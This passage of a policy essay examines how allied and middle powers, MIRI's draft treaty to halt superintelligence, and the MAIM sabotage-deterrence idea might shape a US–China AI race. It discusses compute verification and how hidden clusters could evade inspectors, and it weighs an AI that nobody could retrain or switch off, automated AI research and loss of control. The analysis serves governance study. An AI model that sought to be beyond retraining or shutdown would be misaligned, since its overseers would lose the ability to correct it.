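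In return, allies would demand the best American models on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They could strengthen their position by hosting data centres, buying stakes in AI companies and using AI so widely that cutting them off would cost those companies a lot of revenue. If Washington still refused, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what politicians would consider today.

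A deal on access might last only as long as the United States needed help. Forethought therefore suggests that allies demand kill switches, which would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. If the United States still seemed on course to dominate the world, Forethought suggests that allies press for a slowdown. It also suggests they insist that American superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty, which would still let the United States grow as rich as it liked.

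This last demand addresses the main weakness of Vassal's Wager, which is that a weak ally cannot hold a patron with superintelligence to a promise. But the AI's refusal would bind Washington only if nobody there could retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one or bomb the computers it runs on. Forethought admits that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI. Allies would also struggle to verify that the refusal was binding, because they would have to judge who would win if Americans fought their own AI.

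If nobody can retrain an AI or switch it off, nobody can correct it. An AI meant to guard against American domination would then be beyond human control if its makers had given it the wrong aims. Forethought's more modest first steps avoid this danger. Allies could demand to see the instructions that govern AI systems in the American government, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

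The plan would probably not slow the race, because the allies would help one side win in return for their guarantees. They could ask for something else, such as a limit on AI self-improvement that applies to both countries, but then they would have less to offer in exchange for access.

### Staying neutral or building at home

In *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Anton Leicht argues that how far a country can avoid choosing a side depends on what the great powers think they are competing for. If both treat AI as a weapon, they will share their best models only with trusted partners. A middle power then has to choose a patron, make itself indispensable and prove that it can protect the technology from theft. If they treat AI more like oil, they will sell it to anyone who can pay, and neutral countries can deal with both.

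Leicht thinks countries would face their hardest choice if the United States restricted access to its models while China offered cheaper ones with few conditions. A government that chose the Chinese models could later find that it needed the American ones for its defence. Something similar happened in April 2026. ORF Middle East notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models for anyone to download while Mythos was available to only a few organisations.

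Downloaded models are a useful backup because no foreign government can switch them off. But they do not guarantee access to the next generation of models, and Leicht thinks Chinese companies seem to be abandoning open releases.

According to *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026), many allied politicians drew a different lesson from June and called for "sovereign technology". A national model would protect essential services from another suspension, but it would be hard to keep competitive because middle powers have less capital and fewer leading researchers, and the makers of the best models already use them to build better ones.

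In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht warns that protecting a weak national model could damage the rest of the economy. If a government makes companies use inferior AI, their products become less competitive, so they need protection from imports too. South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries and later returned to world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than the countries they competed with. Ageing economies in Europe and Japan would probably fall further behind while isolated. They might remain comfortable by today's standards but lose most of their influence.

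His argument is strongest against replacing American AI everywhere. A country could keep a weaker model for hospitals, power grids and government offices, and let everyone else buy the best one available. This would cost money, but a sudden suspension of American AI access would do less harm.

Middle powers could also build a frontier model together. According to Reed, Leicht sees promise in the idea but thinks it probably won't happen. As a fallback, Leicht suggests that each country own something that will stay scarce when intelligence is cheap, though the United States would then have a reason to make that thing itself.

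### How long the leverage lasts

All of these strategies except self-sufficiency depend on having something the superpowers need. Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to build their own chip supply chains within a few years. An interview with Leicht on the podcast High Variance, about the options of countries such as the Netherlands, describes the window to act as perhaps "low single-digit years".

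Replacing ASML could take much longer than that. Its extreme ultraviolet machines took about two decades to go from early research to mass production, and better AI would not remove the need to build and test very precise parts. But using the leverage would speed up the search for substitutes. In 2019, Japan tightened export licensing for three chip-making materials that South Korea needed. Korean factories kept running, and the South Korean government responded by funding domestic alternatives.

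The leverage could also expire while the United States still depends on foreign chips. Suppose American compute doubles every year, and a cut-off stops its growth after six months, once companies have used up their stocks of chips. The table shows how much compute the United States would have when it would otherwise have gained a decisive lead.

| When the cut-off begins | Compute the United States has, compared with no cut-off |
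|---|---|
| 24 months before the decisive lead | About 35% |
| 12 months before | About 71% |
| 6 months before | 100% |

In this example, a supplier that waits until the imminent-advantage stage acts too late, even if nobody can replace its product for a decade. If full recursive self-improvement begins within a year, as the specialists questioned by Gladstone AI expected, suppliers need to agree on their conditions now.

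### What each kind of country can offer

| Kind of country | Example | What it can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | South Korea | Memory for most advanced AI chips, on conditions that apply to both powers |
| Host of data centres | Malaysia | Records of where chips are and who uses them |
| Large market | India | Customers for American and Chinese AI companies |
| Nuclear-armed state | France | Resistance to outright military coercion |
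| Mediator | Britain | Meetings that both powers attend, and expertise in testing models |
| State of the global South | Democratic Republic of the Congo | Minerals, and a vote in international bodies |

South Korea would take a large risk by threatening to withhold memory chips, because it depends on the United States for protection against North Korea. Acting together with Japan and the Netherlands would be safer, because Washington could not then single out one country for punishment.

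Malaysia added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* reported in January 2025. That was roughly as much as Meta had worldwide a year earlier. Malaysia now plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. The November rule also requires suppliers to identify a data centre's customers. Washington wants this information to keep chips from China, but inspectors could use similar records to check compliance with a limit on AI development if the records also covered data centres in the United States and China.

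India has more room than most countries to deal with both sides. Its market already matters to AI companies. Anthropic says Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, is giving Anthropic's models to 50,000 employees across 56 countries. The June order still covered those employees because it made no exception for large customers. Buying power has more influence on an AI company than on a government that considers the technology a security threat. India could use it to ask companies for incident reports or outside testing before it buys.

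France builds its own nuclear weapons and missiles, so the US can't disarm it by withholding parts. Forethought recommends keeping a force that could survive a first strike and retaliate, as bargaining power. Such a force may deter an invasion, but a threat to start a nuclear war over the speed of AI research would hardly be credible.

Britain brought American and Chinese officials together at its 2023 AI safety summit. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, wants middle powers to build on such efforts by setting up their own well-funded technical institutions and by continuing to talk to both governments and the AI companies. He accepts that Western mediators will be closer to the American side, which Beijing may hold against them. Technical expertise also didn't protect Britain from the June order. British citizens lost access even though Britain's AI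 Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and much of its tantalum, a metal used in small electronic components. In 2025 it suspended cobalt exports for several months to raise the price. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, so controlling the supply gives the country little influence over AI. It is also under an American arms embargo, so the November rule limits its companies' use of foreign data centres in the same way as China's. Leicht expects low-income countries to have very little leverage. They can still use their votes in international bodies to push for rules that protect them.

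### How a regional war could draw in the great powers

A war between smaller countries could also draw in the great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that researchers have neglected this danger by concentrating on direct confrontation between the great powers. It describes three ways increasingly capable AI could make regional conflicts a cause of great-power war.

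Regional conflicts can draw in great powers most directly when those powers support opposite sides. In the South China Sea, a Chinese clash with Philippine ships could trigger the US–Philippine defence treaty. India and Pakistan now have rival great-power patrons, and at least six foreign states support factions in Sudan's civil war.

Kempkey and colleagues estimate the risk of a great-power war by multiplying the number of regional wars by the share in which great powers back opposing sides, the share of those that create serious pressure to escalate, and the share of those crises that diplomacy fails to calm. For example, 20 regional wars would produce one dangerous crisis if great powers backed opposing sides in a quarter of them and a fifth of those became dangerous. If diplomacy works 95% of the time, the chance of a great-power war is 5%. If AI reduces that success rate to 80%, the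 chance rises to 20%, even though the number of crises is the same.

AI could make a regional conflict more dangerous by leaving leaders less time to think, by attacking the wrong target or by producing fake videos that officials cannot disprove quickly. It could also help diplomats by improving early warning.

The main evidence against this route is that dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War never led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that crisis management succeeded under constant pressure. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, and in 41% of the 58 cases in one study, a great power's commitment to defend an ally failed to stop the adversary from escalating. Neither number measures the risk of a proxy war spreading. But the absence of a direct war is weaker evidence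 than it looks. If there had been 40 proxy wars, each with a 5% chance of spreading, there would still have been a 13% chance that none did.

Regional wars could also damage relations between the great powers without drawing them in directly. Countries change patrons, as three military governments in the Sahel did when they expelled French forces and turned to Russia. Disinformation and new uses of autonomous weapons can become normal. A regional war would endanger the US–China AI dialogue, since Beijing has broken off talks before when tensions rose.

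Regional wars let armies test AI in combat. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and marks about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons and components from the same war. When a weapon succeeds, other countries come under pressure to match it. The effect on the risk of a great-power war depends partly on whether these weapons favour attackers. In Ukraine, cheap drones have inflicted very heavy losses on large armoured assaults, which may help defenders.

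Kempkey and colleagues are more confident about the direction of these effects than about their size. They consider support for opposing sides "somewhat likely" to increase the risk of great-power war but say the increase may be small, and they call the effect of weapons testing plausible but uncertain. Their estimates all assume that highly capable AI spreads to smaller states and armed groups. They did not estimate the risk of a direct great-power war, so they cannot compare the two dangers. They also suggest that regional conflicts make loss of control more likely, but they call this the most speculative part of the paper.

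Countries near these disputes could reduce the risk without knowing much about AI. For example, the Philippines and China could agree on rules for their ships near disputed reefs, and the countries that arm Sudan's factions could stop supplying weapons.

### Taiwan as supplier and flashpoint

Taiwan has the most immediate control over the supply of AI chips, but it may also have the least freedom to use that control. If it withheld chips from American companies, it could lose the support of the one country able to defend it against China. Its government would probably join a supply agreement only if Washington accepted the terms.

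Taiwan's importance to the AI race may make an attack on it more likely. *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI with chips from TSMC, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered. China could achieve its aim by stopping production, without capturing working factories. A blockade or a few missiles would be enough, because TSMC's plants depend on foreign parts, materials and engineers.

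Until recently China had a reason to keep those factories open, because TSMC also makes the H200s that Chinese companies wanted, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. As Beijing turns to domestic processors and Washington tightens its controls, China has less to lose if they stop production. Moving production to Arizona makes an attack on Taiwan less useful as a way to slow the United States, but it could also make Americans less willing to defend the island.

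A Chinese attack on Taiwan would slow American AI most if it came years before the United States gained a decisive lead, but that is when Beijing would have the least reason to think war was necessary. Once American companies were only months from that lead, the chips they needed would already be in their data centres. An attack would then be a poor way to stop them, though a frightened government might still try it.

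## An agreement among many countries to halt superintelligence

Countries that supply chips or host data centres could demand limits that bind both the US and China, but someone would first have to work out what those limits are and how to check compliance. The most detailed attempt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades, while letting people keep using existing systems.

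The treaty would have to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if China stopped too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. They expect the United States and China to lead and other countries to follow, attracted by access to chips or pressured by sanctions.

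### What the treaty would limit

MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty points out that software is hard to monitor. AI chips, however, are expensive objects that pass through a few companies, so the treaty works mainly through hardware. It limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The developer shows inspectors its code and data, uses only approved methods and waits for written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
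| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned |

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so Scher and colleagues use compute as a rough proxy for danger and propose a low limit on training compute. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times the permitted amount. Most new general-purpose models would therefore be smaller than the ones people already use.

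Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, place it in a declared facility and register the location, type and number of its chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, but moving any registered chips would require two weeks' notice and permission. The numbers are best guesses. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) described an earlier draft that set the threshold at eight chips.

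Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Members could buy chips from one another fairly freely, while countries outside the treaty would normally get none. Sales of chip-making machines, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China. The Netherlands would therefore lose control over ASML's exports, and that control gives it most of its influence over the race.

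The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute. The restrictions would cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues compare these restrictions with the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen discovered it.

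A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. This body would answer to an Executive Council, which would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, confiscate hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb an illegal project, including one in a country that never joined.

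A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its registered chips and chip-making equipment. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing that. Scher and colleagues' draft does not require kill switches, but they suggest that the two countries could install them in each other's data centres.

### Finding the chips and checking what they do

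The first task is to find the chips that already exist. Large data centres are easier to find because they use so much electricity and companies often announce them. An H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, according to Scher, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a sizeable town. To find smaller sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Foreign inspectors would accompany the domestic authorities, because neither the US nor China would believe the other's inventory.

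New chips are easier to track. Scher estimated in 2025 that about three factories made the main processors for nearly all AI chips, so inspectors at those factories could count what left. China's growing chip industry adds to the number of factories to inspect, and a country that wanted to cheat would have good reason to build another in secret.

Inspectors would then have to tell training from ordinary use, in which a finished model answers questions or carries out tasks. One method relies on slow cables between groups of chips. During training, each group processes some of the data and regularly sends the others its changes to the model. If the model consists of a trillion one-byte numbers, sending a full set of changes over a link of 25 gigabits per second takes more than five minutes, so 100,000 rounds would take about a year. Sending an answer to a user takes a fraction of a second.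 Slow cables would therefore allow ordinary use but make large training runs impractical, unless developers found ways to send much less data. That possibility is one reason the treaty restricts research into training across many sites.

Inspectors could also ask an operator to declare all the work its chips had done. They could then repeat a random sample of that work on other machines. If 5% of the declared work were false, 100 random checks would find none of it less than 1% of the time. Sampling cannot reveal work that the operator left out, so inspectors would also compare the declaration with the site's power use.

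Chips that report their own activity would be the best solution, but a government that owns them might have the skill and motive to tamper with them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they propose stationing inspectors on site and switching off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

| Task | What inspectors could do now | What remains unsolved |
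|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Spot large data centres from their size and power use | Finding small clusters that a government is helping to hide |
| Track new chips | Count them at known factories | Detecting a secret factory |
| Tell training from ordinary use | Watch the site, restrict cables or switch chips off | Secure reporting by the chips, and dependable ways to repeat samples of work |
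| Check the limits on research | Interview researchers, monitor where they work and protect whistleblowers | Detecting a small secret team |

Scher thinks the limits on research are one of the treaty's weak points. He and his colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But a few people working on an entirely different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers.

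### How long a hidden cluster would need

Suppose a government hides 1,000 H100s in an industrial building. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so the cluster performs about 10^18. It would reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. The table gives times for other cluster sizes and for a run 100 times larger. The first figure for 16 chips and the judgements in the last column come from Scher and colleagues.

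| H100s in the cluster | Time to the limit | Time to 100 times the limit | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | The treaty lets the owner keep it undeclared |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Low |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably good |

The low limit serves as a safety margin. Inspectors would be unlikely to catch the 1,000-chip cluster before it broke the limit, but its model at that point would be weaker than many that already exist. To build something much more capable, the cluster would have to run for years, which would give satellites, spies and worried employees more time to detect it.

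Better algorithms would use up that margin. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After four years at that rate, this cluster could do in 12 days what would take it about two and a half years today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The treaty can keep its margin only if the research limits hold, and they are the hardest part to verify. The Technical Body could lower the compute limits as algorithms improve, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues oppose.

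A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, which must begin within 24 hours of approval. In the meantime, inspectors could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. But approval requires consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The clause is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's own council vote to stop it. Even so, no country had requested a challenge inspection under the convention by 2025.

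A refusal would itself be suspicious, and the two powers would keep spying on each other. The treaty also forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and offers them asylum. Scher and colleagues hope that some people on a secret project would fear superintelligence enough to report the project. That is plausible for a large team, but less so for a few loyal researchers at a military base.

### When the models do the research

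The draft is already somewhat out of date. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that a treaty signed after AI had begun to automate its own development would also need controls on the ordinary use of models.

METR estimates that AI has helped Anthropic double its pace of improvement, which suggests that this point is close or has already passed. A hidden cluster could now run copies of an existing model as AI researchers to look for better algorithms, without a large training run. Interviews with human researchers would not reveal what the copies had found.

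Governments could respond by monitoring what people ask the most capable models to do. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but an inspector would have to distinguish forbidden AI research from the ordinary programming that many customers pay for. Governments could instead withdraw the most capable models, but this would burden users much more than the original treaty. They could not recall models that people had already downloaded.

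### What inspectors would learn

Besides showing whether a country is cheating, close inspection can reveal trade secrets in training code, medical records in a company's data, and war plans in a military data centre. Even the register of chips would show an attacker where to strike. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a country that broke the treaty would know that others could disable its chips.

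The draft tries to protect other secrets. Inspectors would examine code and data on site, leave a record of what they opened and take no storage devices away. Military facilities could rely more on automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreigners. Limits on inspectors' access have worked for weapons. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors weighed and sometimes X-rayed vehicles leaving each other's former missile factories, but could not enter the factories. An AI model is harder to protect, because a thief can copy it onto a small drive or send it over a network, and because inspectors cannot tell from outside a data centre what its chips are computing.

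Each safeguard also makes it easier to hide cheating. If military sites get lighter inspections, a government that wants to cheat will put its secret project in one. If inspections are strict enough to prevent this, inspectors may learn how to copy the technology. The side that is ahead has more to lose from such copying, which gives Washington a practical reason to resist strict verification even if it wants the treaty.

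The problem is worse for other countries. The Technical Body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or Japanese company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would reveal its work to the two governments most able to exploit it, and would need approval from both before starting.

### Two ways to begin without the great powers

In Amadori and colleagues' model of the race, middle powers have few options besides Vassal's Wager. The same researchers have proposed that these countries act first by forming a coalition. Members would ban dangerous AI development at home, restrict trade in AI chips and services with outsiders, and impose heavier penalties as an outsider's research became more dangerous. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence. The United States and China would join once staying outside became too damaging,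 or once enough countries had joined to make a worldwide halt believable.

A 2026 proposal for shared control of compute would also let countries such as France and Britain take the lead, but would give them more power in the final system. An international organisation would control the chips, and every member could monitor and halt dangerous development anywhere in the world. The case for bringing in the great powers is based more on security than on trade. If they refuse to cooperate, nuclear-armed states may fear that a rival's superintelligence will neutralise their nuclear deterrents, and may take dangerous steps to prevent that.

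Both proposals would pressure a great power before it is willing to negotiate, whereas MIRI's treaty depends on American and Chinese leaders changing their minds first. The trade coalition could start sooner, since it needs export laws and customs officers rather than a new system of control over the world's chips. It would be most effective if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all joined. But Washington could retaliate by cutting off their access to American AI, which it showed in June it can do within hours. The coalition would also need to grow quickly, because its leverage over chips may last only a few years.

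The shared-control proposal would remove the great powers' veto over inspections of their own sites, but it would also let any member stop AI work by mistake or for its own advantage. If each of 20 members had a 1% chance of doing this in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one wrongful stop that year would be 18%. A short interruption might be tolerable, but a great power would worry more that a small country, or someone who had hacked that country's controls, could switch off data centres during a war.

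A middle-power coalition could be useful even if neither great power joined at first. Its members could register their own chips, train inspectors and test verification methods on their own data centres. The United States and China would then have a working system to join, and the coalition's experience would answer some of their questions about secrecy.

### What governments have agreed to

No government has signed anything like these proposals. The closest is a statement that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026, available in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reached certain capability levels. They did not name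 those levels or establish the institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also did not call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. That week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

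France organised its own agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The signers listed in A Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) were six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil-society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral. American companies therefore accepted commitments that their government did not. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but none of their countries is on A Haber's list.

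The developers that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose known risks, admit qualified outside evaluators, and have a way to shut their systems down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm. All the signers agreed to work on a common method of assessing risk, a public collection of test results, and early warnings about serious incidents, including loss of control. Several of these measures resemble parts of MIRI's treaty, but the Paris Call sets no limit on training, chips, or research, so a company could keep every promise and still build superintelligence as fast as it could.

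It might also break the promises without penalty. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he had no objection to the text, but that such commitments never work without regulators to follow them up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta are also missing.

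The signers also have little leverage. Of the four countries that dominate the AI chip supply chain outside the United States, only the Netherlands signed either statement. A trade coalition would need the other three, and Japan's position suggests that is far off. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges between countries on assessing risk but stressed that governments could take different approaches to monitoring models.

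On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. His term is about to end, so his successor will have to press countries to meet the deadline.

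In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The panel could help countries agree on what counts as a dangerous capability. Binding enforcement would be much harder, because the United States and China can each veto action by the Security Council. The panel and dialogue could give smaller countries a place to build support for a halt, but could not force either great power to halt.

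### Lost benefits, concentrated power and refusal

A long halt would be expensive. Scher compares it with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was valued at about $4 trillion on the stock market in 2025. The two figures measure different things, but a halt would clearly be politically difficult. It could also delay medical treatments and scientific discoveries that more capable models would have made possible.

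Scher and colleagues reply that existing models and specialised systems would still provide many benefits, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify giving up the rest. Many experts put the risk at around that level, though others think it is far lower. Scher and colleagues also assume that a long halt would reduce the danger much more than a short one. Some AI companies hope to use AI to solve alignment quickly. If that worked, a pause of a few years might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems will be both capable and trustworthy enough to do this. They would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had a record of success over years. Without an agreed test, though, a country tired of waiting could declare the problem solved.

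The treaty would also give governments powers they could abuse, such as tracking researchers and deciding who may train a model. Scher and colleagues argue that the present race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument is strong if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. It is less reassuring to countries outside the Executive Council, because the council's two original members could amend the treaty for everybody. Other members could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Taiwan, despite its chip factories, would not even be a formal member, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections voluntarily, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

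Adding middle powers to the council would make the treaty fairer, but also easier to block as long as the council needs consensus. The treaty could let a majority order inspections while still requiring consensus for amendments. Washington and Beijing would probably resist being outvoted, but countries that supply chip-making equipment could make this change a condition of joining.

The most serious objection is still that the United States or China might refuse to join. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, but argue that leaders would find it once they understood the danger. That is possible, since restraint can serve a country's own interest. But leaders who fear a catastrophe may still race if they distrust their rival or have more faith in their own safety work than in their rival's.

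If an accident changed governments' minds, they would need ready-made ways to verify a treaty. Scher and colleagues recommend starting now by mapping the world's AI chips, running trial inspections and developing chips that can report how their owners use them. A middle power could fund much of this without permission from Washington or Beijing. If nobody does this work before the accident, governments may have to switch off many data centres while they wait years for secure chips, or accept a treaty they cannot properly check.

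## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let its members sabotage or bomb an illegal AI project as a last resort. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect countries to threaten such attacks even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

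Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower knew that launching a nuclear attack would bring about its own ruin. They argue that a country would try to disable a rival's project before it produced superintelligence, because the rival might either control the superintelligence and dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone's survival at risk. If both sides know this, neither gains by racing for a decisive advantage.

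They deny advocating attacks. They expect governments to make such threats anyway and recommend ways to make the standoff less dangerous.

### From espionage to open attack

A government would begin by spying on the rival's project to learn how advanced it was. If it saw a threat, it could move on to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities that threaten more than AI. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down before the damage grows, and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

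*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes how governments could keep this ladder stable. They would tell one another which kinds of AI research they would not tolerate and how they would respond, keep talking as the technology changed, and let each other verify how their data centres were being used. Hendrycks and colleagues also want large data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty, but the more stable versions depend on verification.

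The oddest recommendation is to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting them so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that anyone who prefers the standoff to an American race should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals would then see less of the companies' work and might turn from cyberattacks to missiles. But a company can hardly stay open to a foreign government's hackers while defending against criminals and its own runaway AI agents.

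### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAIM, a state would punish a rival for making progress in AI rather than for attacking, as it would under nuclear deterrence. The rival may have harmed nobody and may be doing research that most people consider legitimate.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | AI research that a rival considers too dangerous |
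| How visible the trigger is | Satellites and radar usually detect a missile launch within minutes | Spies have to judge months of work inside data centres |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Disables or delays an AI project |
| How reliable the response is | Almost certain to cause enormous damage | Unknown, and the rival can rebuild |
| What keeps the standoff stable | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that remain open to attack |

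Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and find all of them missing or doubtful for AI sabotage. Some of their objections are about retaliation, such as whether a country could tell who had attacked it and still hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a country acts against its rival's project before it succeeds. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

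That answers the objections about retaliation, but a country still has to know when to sabotage a rival's project and whether the sabotage will work. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the paper agreed that MAIM is less stable than nuclear deterrence because a rival's progress is hard to see and sabotage might not work.

### Seeing the danger in time

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to treat an "intelligence recursion" as a red line, a point at which they would intervene. In a recursion, thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. This would be the most extreme form of the automated-research stage.

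A government might not be able to tell when its rival had reached that point. David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a finished model can still improve a lot with further training and better tools, in ways that even its developers cannot fully foresee. A foreign spy has to judge this from a distance, and even METR, with Anthropic's internal data, could estimate the company's speed-up only within a wide range. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this is a bigger difficulty than the paper admits.

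Progress may also be too gradual to cross an obvious line. At Google DeepMind, the share of code changes that staff hand over entirely to AI rose by only about a percentage point a month in mid-2026. If that continues, no month will look clearly different to Beijing from the one before. Critics call this salami slicing, because the leader takes a forbidden step in increments that are each too small to justify a response.

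Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the threat. But the victims of such an attack would notice it at once. A vague threat is less useful when the forbidden act is hard to see and the rival can honestly believe that it has not committed it.

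Abecassis also worries that a government would have almost no chance to react if a recursion produced superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months or years. They may be right, but the threat is needed most when progress is fast, which is also when governments have the least time to confirm what they are seeing.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, since a government needs inspections to detect what it is threatening to punish. He would draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large data centres, as MIRI's draft treaty later did.

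### What an attack could achieve

AI projects are currently easy to damage. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier development depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to put underground because of their size and heat. Most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

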